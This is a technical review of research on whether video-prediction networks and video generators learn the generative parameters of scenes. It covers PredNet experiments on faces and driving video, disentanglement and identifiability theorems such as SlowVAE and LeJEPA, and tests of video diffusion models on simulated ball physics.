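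They rendered 200 new faces at several levels of caricature. At level 1, every component has a magnitude of 1, which puts the face as far from the average as a typical training face. At level 2, every magnitude is 2 and the distance from the average is 22.8, well beyond what random draws would produce in 16,000 training sequences. For each level, they averaged the activity of the error units within each layer and then across layers. After training on rotating faces, the response rose with the level of caricature. Lotter found the same pattern in every error layer, with the weakest response to the average face and stronger responses in both directions away from it.

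A network with random weights also responded more strongly to caricatures, probably because exaggerated faces have more contrast and sharper edges. Lotter and colleagues therefore measured how much training added. Training on rotating faces increased the effect well beyond the random network's. Training on the same images without motion increased it less, and training on unrelated videos filmed from a car also gave a weaker effect than the rotating faces.

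The most informative comparison changed the generative parameters of the training set. Lotter and colleagues trained another PredNet on rotating faces whose components had half the usual standard deviation, so all the faces were closer to the average. If the error units respond to how unusual a face is relative to the training set, the same test faces should produce a stronger response in this network, and they did. An explanation based on contrast alone doesn't predict this, because the test images were the same. To repeat the comparison with photographs, someone would have to measure how unusual each person's face is and assemble a training set that varies half as much but is otherwise alike.

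In the representation units R, which the decoding experiments had used, training on the original rotating faces by contrast weakened the response to caricatures compared with random weights. Only the training set with half the deviation strengthened it. The resemblance to the monkey neurons therefore concerns mainly the error units and their targets. Training on a task other than prediction can also produce it. When Lotter and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image classifier, to judge whether two pictures showed the same face, its response to caricatures also increased, though somewhat less than that of PredNet's error units.

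### One head at a constant speed

Each sequence shows a single face with no other object passing in front of it, so the network never has to work out which pixels belong together or remember something that has gone out of sight. The test faces and rotation speeds come from the same distributions as those used in training, so high test scores don't show how well the network would perform on a head that turns faster than any in the training set.

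The head always turns at a constant velocity. A network could estimate the speed from the first two frames and keep that value, or it could estimate the speed again at every frame. Both strategies give the same activations for speed on these sequences, so no probe can distinguish them. Sequences in which the head speeds up or stops would show which strategy a network uses, because only the second would follow the change.

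The future is also nearly certain. The first two frames determine the rest of the motion, so the predictor only has to guess the part of the face that hasn't come into view. In the 2015 experiment, Lotter and colleagues tried feeding the predictor random numbers so that it could produce several possible next frames, but the resulting pictures were almost indistinguishable. They suspected this was because the sequences were deterministic. Lotter acknowledges that PredNet can't represent alternatives either. He gives the example of a car at a T-junction, which will turn either left or right. A network trained on average pixel error would predict a mixture of the two.

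Lotter and colleagues described these as highly simplified artificial worlds with few degrees of freedom, and called the extension to real images an obvious priority. Some vision scientists still use PredNet as a small model of the visual system. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, for example, describes PredNet units that respond according to which side of an edge belongs to an object. But the face experiments are historical results on small networks. The 2015 predictor had one recurrent layer of 1,024 units, and PredNet learned from grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, so their scores can't be applied to the large video encoders and generators of 2026.

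## The same predictive network trained on car-camera video

In the second half of the PredNet paper, Lotter and colleagues trained the network on KITTI, a set of videos from a camera on the roof of a car driving through a German city and its surroundings. These videos are far more complex than the earlier clips of a single rendered head turning, because the camera moves, other vehicles move independently of it, and new stretches of road keep coming into view.

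Lotter and colleagues took ten-frame sequences from 57 recording sessions and shrank them to 128 by 160 pixels. This gave them about 41,000 frames, compared with the 160,000 used to train the face network. They ran a new random search over the settings, which led to a network with four layers instead of five, and trained it from random weights, so it used nothing the face network had learned about heads. They kept the architecture and the hypothesis that a network has to model the objects in a scene to predict the next frame.

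### Predicting the next frame of a drive

The test videos came from CalTech Pedestrian, filmed from a car's dashboard in Los Angeles. This is a stricter test than the one on faces, because the city, car and camera position all differed from those in the training videos. Lotter and colleagues matched only the frame rate and image size.

| Method | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| PredNet, L₀ | 0.00313 | 0.884 |
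| PredNet, L_all | 0.00333 | 0.875 |
| Encoder-decoder control | 0.00367 | 0.865 |
| Copy of the last frame | 0.00795 | 0.762 |

L₀ is again the version trained on pixel errors alone, and L_all is the version trained on the errors of every layer. The four methods rank in the same order as on the faces. PredNet's lead over the control is about the same, 15% on the streets and 16% on the faces, but its lead over copying is much smaller. The squared error from copying was about eight times PredNet's on the faces but only two and a half times on the streets. One reason is that most pixels barely change from one frame of a drive to the next, so copying is already a decent prediction.

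The change of city seems to have reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. Lotter and colleagues' 2018 follow-up paper reports that PredNet's error on KITTI itself was 2.8 times smaller than the error from copying the previous frame. On CalTech Pedestrian, L_all's error was 2.4 times smaller. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, since they also depend on how much changes between frames in each dataset.

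Lotter and colleagues ran further controls to find out why PredNet did better than the encoder-decoder. Doubling the number of filters in the encoder-decoder's upward path made it overfit and perform worse. Letting it pass prediction errors upwards at the pixel layer alone reduced its error to 0.00341, which closed about half the gap. PredNet also did better with each of four other randomly chosen sets of settings. Its advantage over other designs was less consistent. When Lotter and colleagues retrained PredNet on Human3.6M, a dataset of filmed people, a competing model had about half its squared error, though they had not tuned PredNet's settings for that dataset.

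To check that the network trained on car-camera video used motion, the researchers gave it a sequence with the frames scrambled. Its predictions became blurry and mostly resembled the preceding frame. With the frames in order, it moved a passing car along its path and filled in the road behind the car. The researchers judged these results by eye on a handful of sequences.

A rendered stimulus allowed a more exact check. In the 2018 paper, Lotter and colleagues gave a KITTI-trained PredNet a bar that rotated by 6° per frame, and measured the angle of the predicted bar by comparing it with bars drawn at steps of 0.1°. The prediction lagged 1.4° behind the true bar on average, whereas a copy of the last frame would have lagged by 6°. The network therefore anticipated about three quarters of the movement, so some of what it had learned about motion from street video also applied to a bar on a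 plain background. The test doesn't show where or how the activations encode the speed of rotation, because it measures only the network's output.

### Steering angle, the one recorded cause

Lotter and colleagues knew 134 generative parameters for each face sequence, but for car video they tested only the steering angle. They used a dataset from the driving-software company Comma.ai, which contains 11 videos, about seven hours of mostly highway driving, with the angle logged throughout. They again trained new networks to predict frames, this time on the Comma.ai videos, so they did not use the network trained on KITTI street video in this test either.

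Lotter and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the representation units of all layers after the tenth frame. To limit the number of inputs, they first averaged the lower layers over neighbouring positions until their grids matched the top layer's. With 1,000 labelled examples, the probe on L₀ explained 74% of the variance in steering angle. They reported a 35% advantage over the encoder-decoder. If that means 35% lower squared error, the encoder-decoder explained about 60% of the variance.

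With 25,000 labelled examples, PredNet's squared error fell to 2.14 degrees², a typical error of 1.5°. The paper compares this with a network from Comma.ai's own code, trained end to end to output the steering angle, which had an error of about 4 degrees² after 396,000 labelled examples. PredNet used about a sixteenth as many labels, but it had the advantage of receiving ten frames, while the Comma.ai network received only one.

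Lotter and colleagues took the test stretches from the same 11 videos as the training examples. They held out a continuous chunk of each video, 5% of its length, or about two minutes of an average 38-minute video, and discarded the ten frames on either side. This removes most of the risk of near-identical frames in training and test. The test doesn't show how well the probe would do with a different car, or on a road that appears in none of the videos.

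The probe's score also can't separate the contributions of road shape and motion. Drivers steer to follow the road, so the bend visible in a single frame predicts the steering angle, as does the sideways movement of the picture between frames. The probe did reasonably well after one frame, when the network had no information about motion, and improved as more frames came in, so both cues probably contribute. With a renderer, an experimenter could set the bend and the steering angle independently, so that the car sometimes drives straight on where the road curves. Filming such cases on a highway would be impractical.

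The result shows that training helped, since even the weaker version, L_all, strongly outperformed random weights. It gives weaker support to the broader hypothesis, because the steering angle describes the movement of the camera, not of the objects in the scene. There were no recorded values for an oncoming car's speed, distance or shape to compare with the activations, only predicted frames to look at.

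### The two loss settings change places

L_all identified faces better than L₀, but on the Comma.ai videos it did worse than L₀ at steering and slightly worse than the encoder-decoder.

L₀ had the lowest prediction error on both rendered faces and filmed streets, with L_all 3% behind on faces and 6% behind on streets. But the activations from L_all were more useful for identity, while those from L₀ were more useful for steering. Choosing a loss by how useful its activations were on the faces would therefore have given the wrong one for a steering system. Choosing by prediction error would have picked L₀ for both tasks, which was wrong for identity.

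The quantity tested changed along with the kind of video, so the rendering can't yet be identified as the cause. Identity is a static parameter, while steering shows up largely in motion. Lotter and colleagues conclude only that different tasks may call for different layer weights. The face results give this some support, because the extra loss mattered more for identity than for speed, with the largest difference between the two versions on the first identity component. Rendered drives with known steering angles would separate the two explanations. If L₀ also did better on those, the quantity would be responsible, and if L_all did better, the difference between rendered and filmed video would be the likelier cause. Until then, a ranking of designs on synthetic sequences is evidence about the quantity tested and only weak evidence about others.

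Later work has nevertheless kept the ranking from the faces. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) retrained PredNet on filmed clips and used L_all, on the grounds that it reconstructs worse but classifies better. The only classification test in the original PredNet paper used rendered faces.

### An independent test on filmed hand actions

Driving video suits PredNet because the picture moves almost continuously. *PredNet and Predictive Coding* (Rane, Szügyi and colleagues, 2020) uses a harder dataset, Something-something, which has 220,000 crowd-sourced videos with 174 action labels. Many of the labels differ only in what happens over time, such as "putting something on a table" and "pretending to put something on a table". In most video datasets, a single frame can reveal the label, as a green field does for football.

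They trained ten versions of PredNet, with four to seven layers, several image sizes and rates of 3, 6 or 12 frames per second. Copying the last frame would score well on videos with little movement, so they calculated image similarity only for frames that differ from the one before. They also used a measure that scores a prediction lower the more it resembles the preceding frame.

PredNet's predictions fell into three patterns. If nothing had moved in the previous two frames, it copied the last one. If something had moved smoothly, it continued the movement. Otherwise it blurred the region around the moving object. A thumb that could go up, go down or stay where it was posed the same problem as Lotter's car at a T-junction, and PredNet blurred the possible outcomes together.

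Performance also varied greatly with the frame rate. PredNet fell back on copying both at high rates, where almost nothing changes between frames, and at low rates, where objects jump. It also did poorly at predicting further ahead. When Rane and colleagues fed its predictions back in as input, it reverted to copying after two steps. Lotter and colleagues had found that on street videos, the error of a version with extra training on its own predictions stayed well below that of copying for ten steps. The difference may come from the videos, because a moving car will usually still be moving a second later, which isn't true of a hand.

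L₀ again predicted better than L_all on every measure. Rane and colleagues see this as evidence against PredNet as a model of predictive coding, the theory that inspired it, because in that theory every layer should benefit from reducing its own error. The result is less surprising as a comparison of loss settings, because L₀ trains the network only to reduce pixel error, and all the measures are calculated from pixels.

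To test the activations, Rane and colleagues attached a classifier for the action labels to the top layer and trained it together with the rest of the network. The combined model, PredNet+, got 28.2% of the labels right. A baseline from the dataset's creators had reached 11.5%, and the best result they knew of was 51.38%. Using a different classifier or loss changed the score by at most 0.6 points, so Rane and colleagues infer that the top layer held no further information about the action.

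This result is limited evidence about prediction as a training method. The labels also shaped the network's weights, so the 28.2% score doesn't measure what it learned from prediction alone. Rane and colleagues give no score for a network with random weights, or for one trained only to predict. They also used only the top layer, whereas the steering probe used every layer. The result shows that PredNet+ was a poor action classifier by the standards of its day, and adding the labels made its predicted frames worse.

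They had expected the opposite, because PredNet+ feeds its guess about the label back into the prediction, and knowing the action ought to help. They therefore repeated the test on synthetic video of a handwritten digit moving in one of eight directions over a background of random shapes, with the direction of the coming movement as the label. Here the feedback helped, reducing the average pixel error by about 4% compared with plain PredNet.

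As with the choice of loss, a design change that worked on synthetic sequences failed on natural video. Again, the two tests differed in more than the type of video. A direction of movement determines almost exactly where the digit's pixels will go, while "putting something on a table" doesn't specify which object, hand or part of the picture is involved. The gain on the synthetic sequences was also small, and plain PredNet beat copying the previous frame by only about 5% on the digits.

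### Later checks

Lotter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but others have tested PredNet since. Gütlin and colleagues compared it with networks of their own design, which had nearly the same number of weights and learned from the same filmed clips. They recorded the activations of each network's deepest layer and trained simple classifiers on them to recognise actions. The labels could not influence the networks, as they could in PredNet+. Three of the new networks beat PredNet on both test datasets with both kinds of classifier.

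They also compared the networks' activations with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. In each of seven visual regions, the trained PredNet did not match the scans significantly better than one of the new networks with random weights. This baseline has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that training left PredNet's own match unchanged, but a network with random weights is a weak baseline.

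The training conditions may have hurt PredNet's performance. The clips ran at 3.2 frames per second, close to the lowest rate Rane and colleagues had tried. They had found that PredNet tends to copy the previous frame when objects jump between frames. Gütlin and colleagues also kept the original paper's settings, including the L_all weights that had done worse at steering. Their comparison fairly tests the published settings on short everyday clips, but it doesn't show how well PredNet could do on them with a higher frame rate and the other loss.

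In a master's thesis from Delft, *Evaluating Predictive Coding Video Prediction Algorithm, Prednet, For Evidence Of Structure Learning*, Ledbetter (2024) tested PredNet on synthetic videos of simple shapes whose class determines how they move. Crosses move down, for example, and ellipses move to the right. PredNet learned to predict the movement correctly from a single frame, without any earlier motion to continue, so its habit of copying still scenes is not built into the architecture. Copying is a sensible guess for the Something-something videos because a still hand, unlike Ledbetter's shapes, may do any number of things next.

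Ledbetter also searched the trained network for single units or feature maps that represent a class or its movement, and found none. Ledbetter therefore suggested that groups of units encode the class jointly.

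## Sequences whose objects move as they do in natural video

A linear probe can read information that is spread over many units, as it may have been in Ledbetter's PredNet, because the experimenter supplies the true values. Without those values, a network that receives only video can reliably recover each generative parameter separately only if the parameters are identifiable. Parameters are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly contains the same parameters, apart from harmless differences such as their order or sign. For video, identifiability depends on how the parameters change from frame to frame.

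### Why single pictures are not enough

Suppose a program draws a disc from two numbers, its horizontal position a and its size b, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

In the plane of a and b, this is a rotation by 45°. The distribution of points is round, so the rotation leaves it unchanged, and u and v are again independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A second program could take u and v as its inputs, compute a and b from them, and draw the same disc. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. Moving the disc sideways changes one input in the first program and both inputs in the second, but no one can tell from the pictures which program drew them.

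Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent parameters with a probability density. Their proof stretches each parameter until it is normally distributed, rotates the result, and reverses the stretching. The new parameters have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all the old ones. Infinitely many rotations do this, so infinitely many models fit the pictures equally well. A network can still find the right model, but only if something besides the pictures' distribution favours it, such as the network's architecture or additional structure in the data.

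Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks to see how often this happens. All were variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a few uncertain numbers, with a penalty that keeps them close to a standard normal distribution. The researchers compared six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts, on seven sets of pictures. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in how well the networks separated the parameters. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Settings that worked well on one set of pictures did at least as well as a random choice on another set in only 59% of trials. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without the true parameters.

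The best known of these sets is dSprites, whose 737,280 pictures cover every combination of three white shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart), six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions. Another, 3D Shapes, shows rendered three-dimensional scenes with four types of object. Both sets vary their parameters independently and contain no motion. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the usual measures for scoring networks on such sets don't always agree on which networks separate the parameters. Locatello and colleagues named temporal structure as a promising way around their negative result.

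### How far objects move between frames

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) followed up this suggestion in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* by measuring natural motion. They used two collections of videos in which people had already outlined the objects. YouTube-VOS covers many kinds of object and has outlines for every fifth frame, or six frames per second. KITTI-MOTS follows pedestrians in street scenes. For each outlined object, the researchers calculated the centre and area of its silhouette and how much these changed between successive outlined frames. This gave 234,652 transitions from YouTube-VOS and 82,506 from KITTI-MOTS.

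Most changes were tiny and a few were very large. To describe this, Klindt and colleagues fitted a generalised Laplace distribution, in which a change of size Δ has a probability density proportional to

exp(−λ|Δ|^α)

Here λ sets the typical size of the changes, and α sets the shape of their distribution. With α = 2 the distribution is normal, and with α = 1 it is an ordinary Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Smaller values of α make the peak sharper and the tails heavier.

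| Change in | α, YouTube-VOS | α, KITTI-MOTS |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Vertical position | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Size | 0.44 | 0.45 |

With α = 0.5, about half of all changes are smaller than a quarter of the standard deviation, compared with 20% in a normal distribution. But 2.2% are larger than three standard deviations, about eight times as many as in a normal distribution. The data have even heavier tails than the fitted distributions. Their kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, was between 36 and 76, compared with 25 for a distribution with α = 0.5 and 3 for a normal one.

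These measurements describe silhouettes in a flat picture, and Klindt and colleagues point out that the movements of objects in three-dimensional space may have different statistics. Some of the large changes may not be movements. When a pedestrian steps behind a parked car, the visible silhouette shrinks and its centre jumps, even if the person keeps walking at the same pace.

### A theorem about small steps and rare jumps

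Klindt and colleagues used these measurements to model how pairs of neighbouring frames arise. The parameters of the earlier frame are independent and normally distributed. Each parameter then changes by an independent step, drawn from a generalised Laplace distribution, to give its value in the later frame. An unknown function g turns the parameters of each frame into a picture.

Their theorem applies to a learned model that has the same form, with the correct α and λ, and reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly. If α is below 2 and the function g never produces the same picture from two different settings of the parameters, the learned parameters are the true ones except for their order and signs.

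The proof examines the function that converts between the true parameters and the learned ones. To leave the distribution of pairs unchanged, this function must preserve the distance of every point from the origin and, for any two points, the sum of |Δ|^α over all parameters. A rotation preserves the distance but can change the sum. Suppose the disc moves sideways by 1 and keeps its size. With α = 0.5, the sum is 1. After a rotation by 45°, the same movement changes two parameters by 0.71 each, and the sum is 1.68. The rotated model therefore gives the movement a different probability, and its pairs of pictures no longer match the data. With α = 2, the sum after rotation is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so if the steps are normally distributed, the rotation is as undetectable as it is in single pictures.

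The rare large jumps help to separate the parameters. When an object moves far sideways while its size barely changes, a model that mixes position and size has to represent the move as two large changes at once, a combination that is unlikely when large changes are rare.

### SlowVAE

To test the theorem, Klindt and colleagues built a variational autoencoder that learns from pairs of frames and called it SlowVAE. Its encoder turns each picture x into a normal distribution q over the values z of its units, and its decoder redraws the picture from them. Training maximises

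E[log p(xₜ₋₁, xₜ | zₜ₋₁, zₜ)] − D(q(zₜ₋₁|xₜ₋₁) ‖ p(zₜ₋₁)) − γ E[D(q(zₜ|xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|zₜ₋₁))]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second keeps the units for the earlier frame close to a standard normal distribution, as in any variational autoencoder. The third is new and keeps the units for the later frame close to a Laplace distribution centred on their earlier values.

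The third term in effect penalizes the absolute size of each unit's change. A change of 1 in a single unit adds a penalty of 1, while the same change spread evenly over two units adds 1.41, so the penalty is lower when each common kind of movement has its own unit. A penalty on squared changes would be the same in both cases. Klindt and colleagues used α = 1 because it gives a simple formula, although their data suggested about 0.5. They kept γ = 10 and λ = 6 in all their experiments.

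### Natural Sprites and KITTI Masks

Klindt and colleagues worked toward filmed video in stages, starting with pairs of dSprites images made in two ways. In the uniform version, a random number of parameters change, and each takes a new value from anywhere in its range. In the Laplace version, the new values are usually close to the old ones.

Each image pair in Natural Sprites shows a simple artificial shape that moves as a real object did in natural video. A program draws the shape with the object's position and size in two neighbouring outlined frames of YouTube-VOS, and keeps its type, colour and orientation constant within the pair. KITTI Masks contains 84,626 silhouettes taken from real footage, in 2,120 sequences that each show one pedestrian.

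The score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each parameter with a different unit and averages the absolute rank correlations. A perfect score is 100. Unlike a probe, the MCC can't combine several units to predict a parameter. The table gives averages over ten random starts. PCL (permutation-contrastive learning) learns to distinguish real pairs of frames from shuffled ones, and Ada-GVAE is an autoencoder that assumes only some parameters change within a pair.

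| Pairs of pictures | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, uniform changes | 41.6 | 46.0 | 58.8 |
| dSprites, Laplace changes | 67.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 |
| Natural Sprites | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| KITTI Masks, 0.05 s apart | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| KITTI Masks, 0.15 s apart | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 |

SlowVAE did best on KITTI Masks, especially with the longer gap between frames. In the run that Klindt and colleagues show in detail, single units had correlations of 95 with vertical position and size, and 81 with horizontal position.

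On Natural Sprites, all three methods scored about 50. The scores may be low partly because the measure also includes shape type and orientation. A square rotated by 90° looks the same but has a different label, and shape types have no natural order, which a rank correlation requires. The Natural Sprites scores are therefore poor evidence about natural motion. On KITTI Masks, the measure includes only position and size, which avoids the problem.

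However, those two quantities were measured from the silhouette rather than used to generate it. The pedestrian's posture also changes the picture, but no score covers it. The area is the number of pixels in the silhouette, so a linear probe on the input would recover it perfectly. SlowVAE's result shows only that training led separate units to encode size and position.

Replacing the Laplace steps with normally distributed ones tested the theorem more directly. On the Laplace version of dSprites, SlowVAE's score of 69.8 fell to 52.0 at best, and on Natural Sprites it fell from 49.1 to 35.2. On KITTI Masks with the longer gap, it fell only from 79.6 to 78.2. This comparison slightly favours the normal steps, because 78.2 is the best result from six penalty strengths and SlowVAE used one fixed strength. Even so, the Laplace steps, which are central to the theorem, made the least difference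 on the most natural data. This may be because variational autoencoders tend to align their units with the directions in which the pictures vary most, which may already have separated size from position in the silhouettes.

### What constant and uniform velocities leave out

In the 2015 face sequences, each head turned at a constant speed drawn from a uniform distribution, so small turns were no more common than large ones and a turning head never stopped. Klindt and colleagues call the uniform changes in their own comparison "certainly unnatural", and the rotating faces differ in much the same way from the motion they measured in natural video.

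The distribution of changes can alter which method looks better. On the same set of dSprites images, PCL beat Ada-GVAE by 11 points when the parameter changes followed a Laplace distribution, but was 4 points behind when they were uniform. Natural-looking changes alone don't guarantee the right ranking, because PCL came last on KITTI Masks, as it had with the uniform changes.

The distribution of speeds also affects what a high R² for velocity shows. In a distribution with α = 0.5, the 2.2% of steps more than three standard deviations from the mean account for about half of the variance, so a probe could score well on natural motion by getting these large steps right while missing most of the small ones. With uniform speeds, no step is more than 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, so the same R² requires reasonable accuracy over the whole range. Comparing the 0.986 for rotation speed in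 the face experiment with a score from natural video therefore requires knowing how each set of speeds is distributed.

A network might separate the parameters for a reason that holds only in the synthetic sequences. If pan and roll speeds are independent and uniform, their possible combinations fill a rectangle, which looks different after a rotation by 45°. A network could use the rectangle's sharp edges to find the directions that correspond to pan and roll. Natural motion has no such edges, so success on the uniform sequences wouldn't show that the network could separate the same parameters in natural video.

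### Encoders that do not redraw the picture

SlowVAE has to reconstruct its input, but V-JEPA and similar encoders do not. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a theorem about a related encoder, LeJEPA. One term in LeJEPA's training loss makes the activations for two related views, such as neighbouring frames, as similar as possible. A second term keeps the distribution of the activations normal, with equal variance in every direction.

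The theorem assumes that the parameters are independent and normally distributed and that each has a correlation of ρ between the two views. An activation that depends linearly on the parameters also has a correlation of ρ. A quadratic part has a correlation of only ρ² and a cubic part ρ³, which are 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. Any curvature therefore makes the activations for the two views less similar, so the best possible encoder only rotates the true parameters. Only the normal distribution gives this guarantee under the paper's assumptions of independence, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time.

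A linear probe can undo a rotation, so on such an encoder it would reach an R² of 1 for every parameter. The MCC could still be low, because each unit may mix all the parameters. The theorem gives a condition under which linear probes are certain to work, a guarantee that the experiments with faces lacked. Natural video doesn't appear to meet this condition, because the theorem assumes normally distributed steps (α = 2), and α was near 0.5 in the 2020 measurements.

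Training also never reaches the exact optimum, and Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero bound the resulting error. If the training loss is 0.01 above its minimum and the distribution of activations is otherwise perfect, the upper bound on the squared error is 0.06 with ρ = 0.9 and 0.76 with ρ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when frames are almost identical. SlowVAE, a different method, also did better on KITTI Masks when the frames were further apart.

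In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) show how to remove the remaining rotation after training. Each parameter affects a set of observed variables, which they call its footprint. If one parameter affects only the left half of a picture and another only the right half, any mixture of them affects both halves. Their method therefore looks for the rotation that gives the fewest dependencies between parameters and observed variables. This recovers the individual parameters, except for their order and sign, if no two footprints are identical and dependencies don't cancel out by accident.

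The condition on footprints is weaker than those in earlier work, but simple videos can violate it. If the observed variables are pixels and a ball can go anywhere in the frame, its horizontal and vertical positions each affect every pixel at some point. Their footprints are then identical, so the method can't separate them. The method would work if objects stayed in different parts of the picture, or if the observed variables weren't raw pixels.

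### Hidden objects, linked causes and crowded scenes

Occlusion breaks the assumption that different parameters give different pictures. While a ball is behind a box, every hidden position produces the same frame. Klindt and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, but their data contained few such cases because they left out silhouettes of fewer than 30 pixels and pairs with the object missing from one frame. The hidden position can often be inferred from earlier frames, since a ball that rolled behind the box at a steady speed is probably still rolling. *Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement* (2025) describes a 2024 method, CaRiNG, as a step towards theory for such non-invertible generators.

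Klindt and colleagues also found dependencies between the changes in position and size in both collections of videos. To test their effect, they shuffled the Natural Sprites data, combining the horizontal movement from one clip with the vertical movement from another. SlowVAE's score rose from 49.1 to 52.9 after shuffling, but the change was not significant. On a version with discrete values, three of seven measures were significantly better with the natural dependencies left in. Dependence therefore seemed to do little harm, though harm would be hard to detect in scores this low.

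Theorems that allow dependent parameters usually require something else, such as interventions in the scene. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) assumes both that the parameters' behaviour varies enough between conditions and that each parameter affects only part of the observation. Combining the two assumptions allows each to be weaker than it would have to be alone. The encoder in *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), A-JEPA, also receives an agent's actions, and it can recover causally linked parameters if those actions change how the parameters develop. In simulated systems, recovery improved as the actions changed the dynamics in more varied ways. Most footage has no record of anyone's actions. Car video with a logged steering angle is an exception, but the steering doesn't control the other cars.

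The theorems for SlowVAE and LeJEPA also assume a fixed list of parameters. In a video of a street, the number of parameters changes as pedestrians enter and leave, because each has a position and a size. Object-centric networks handle this by giving every object its own group of activations, called a slot. For video, the slot has to stay with the same object from frame to frame. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) calls this a significant extra difficulty. Early video models such as SAVi often relied on outside information to track objects, while newer ones such as TC-Slot learn to track them from the video itself. Klindt and colleagues saw no reason why their preference for sparse changes wouldn't help such networks, but they tested it only on one object at a time.

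## Video generators trained only on simulated moving balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models on clips of simulated balls whose speeds and sizes they controlled, then tested the models on speeds and sizes that were not in those clips. Lotter and colleagues did not run a similar test of PredNet on heads that turned faster than those in its training set.

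When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora, it claimed that scaling up such models is a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Kang and colleagues wanted to test this claim with simple physical laws. A ball with no force acting on it keeps its speed, whatever that speed is, so a generator that had learned this law would also apply it to speeds missing from its training clips.

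### Three kinds of motion

The physics program Box2D calculates the motion in a square world 10 units wide. Each clip covers 3.2 seconds in 32 frames of 128 by 128 pixels. If the picture shows the whole world, a ball travelling at 1 unit per second moves about 1.3 pixels per frame.

In uniform motion, one ball moves horizontally at a constant speed. In parabolic motion, a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under gravity, which is the same in every clip. In a collision, two balls of different sizes and speeds meet head-on and rebound without losing energy. The velocity of the first ball after the impact is

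v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and v₁ and v₂ are the velocities before the impact. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. Apart from the random starting positions, uniform and parabolic motion have two generative parameters, radius and speed, and a collision has four.

The balls in the training clips had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. For the out-of-distribution tests, Kang and colleagues used radii from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 1.5 to 2, and speeds from 0 to 0.8 and from 4.5 to 6. Some tests changed only the radius or only the speed, and others changed both.

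The main experiments used models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million weights and training sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips, with separate models for each kind of motion. Training started from random weights and ran for 100,000 steps with 256 clips each, so each clip in the smallest training set was used about 850 times. Only the autoencoder, which compresses the clips, was trained beforehand on ordinary images and videos, and its weights stayed fixed. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to determine the velocity, and generated the other 29.

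### Measuring speed in generated frames

A generated clip has no known parameters, so Kang and colleagues measured the balls' velocities from the pixels. They took the average position of a ball's coloured pixels as its centre and calculated how far the centre moved between frames. In collisions, they told the balls apart by colour and used only the frames after the impact. They left out frames in which part of a ball was outside the picture. A clip's error is the average absolute difference between the measured velocity and the true velocity from the simulator.

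This method has a small error even on the simulator's own clips, at 0.010 for uniform motion, 0.012 for collisions and 0.021 for parabolic motion. Compressing and decompressing the clips with the autoencoder raised these figures by at most 0.0014, so errors much larger than these must come from the diffusion model.

The errors for uniform motion were as follows.

| Source of the clips | Inside the training range | Outside the training range |
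|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Model with 89.5 million weights | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Model with 310 million weights, 3 million clips | 0.012 | 0.427 |

Inside the range, more data and larger models reduced the error for all three kinds of motion. For uniform motion, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to almost the limit of the measurement. Outside the range, the errors were at least ten times as large and did not shrink with scale. According to the project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, an even larger model with 456 million weights did no better on uniform motion.

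If a generator always replaced an unfamiliar speed with the nearest one from training, its average error would be 0.6 for the slow test balls and 1.25 for the fast ones, assuming evenly spread speeds. The measured average of 0.427 also includes clips in which only the ball's size was unfamiliar, so it is hard to tell how close the generated speeds came to the training range.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they couldn't read the parameters from the frames. In the collision task, they gave a model the balls' initial states as numbers along with the frames. This didn't reduce the error inside the training range and slightly increased it outside. A description in words made the error outside the range much larger. Since supplying the speed directly didn't solve the problem, the difficulty seems to lie in how the models use an unfamiliar speed.

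### Gaps in the training range

In other experiments, Kang and colleagues removed speeds from the middle of the training range. When the model trained only on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, it tended to make a ball that started at an intermediate speed speed up or slow down towards one of those two ranges. When the gap was narrower, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. It also did better when the researchers restored part of the missing range, even though the number of clips stayed at 200,000.

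For collisions, the training data left out square regions of the plane formed by the two balls' initial speeds. When training clips surrounded a region on all sides, errors inside it were about as small as for pairs of speeds used in training, even when the region was large. Errors were large only beyond the outer edge of the training data.

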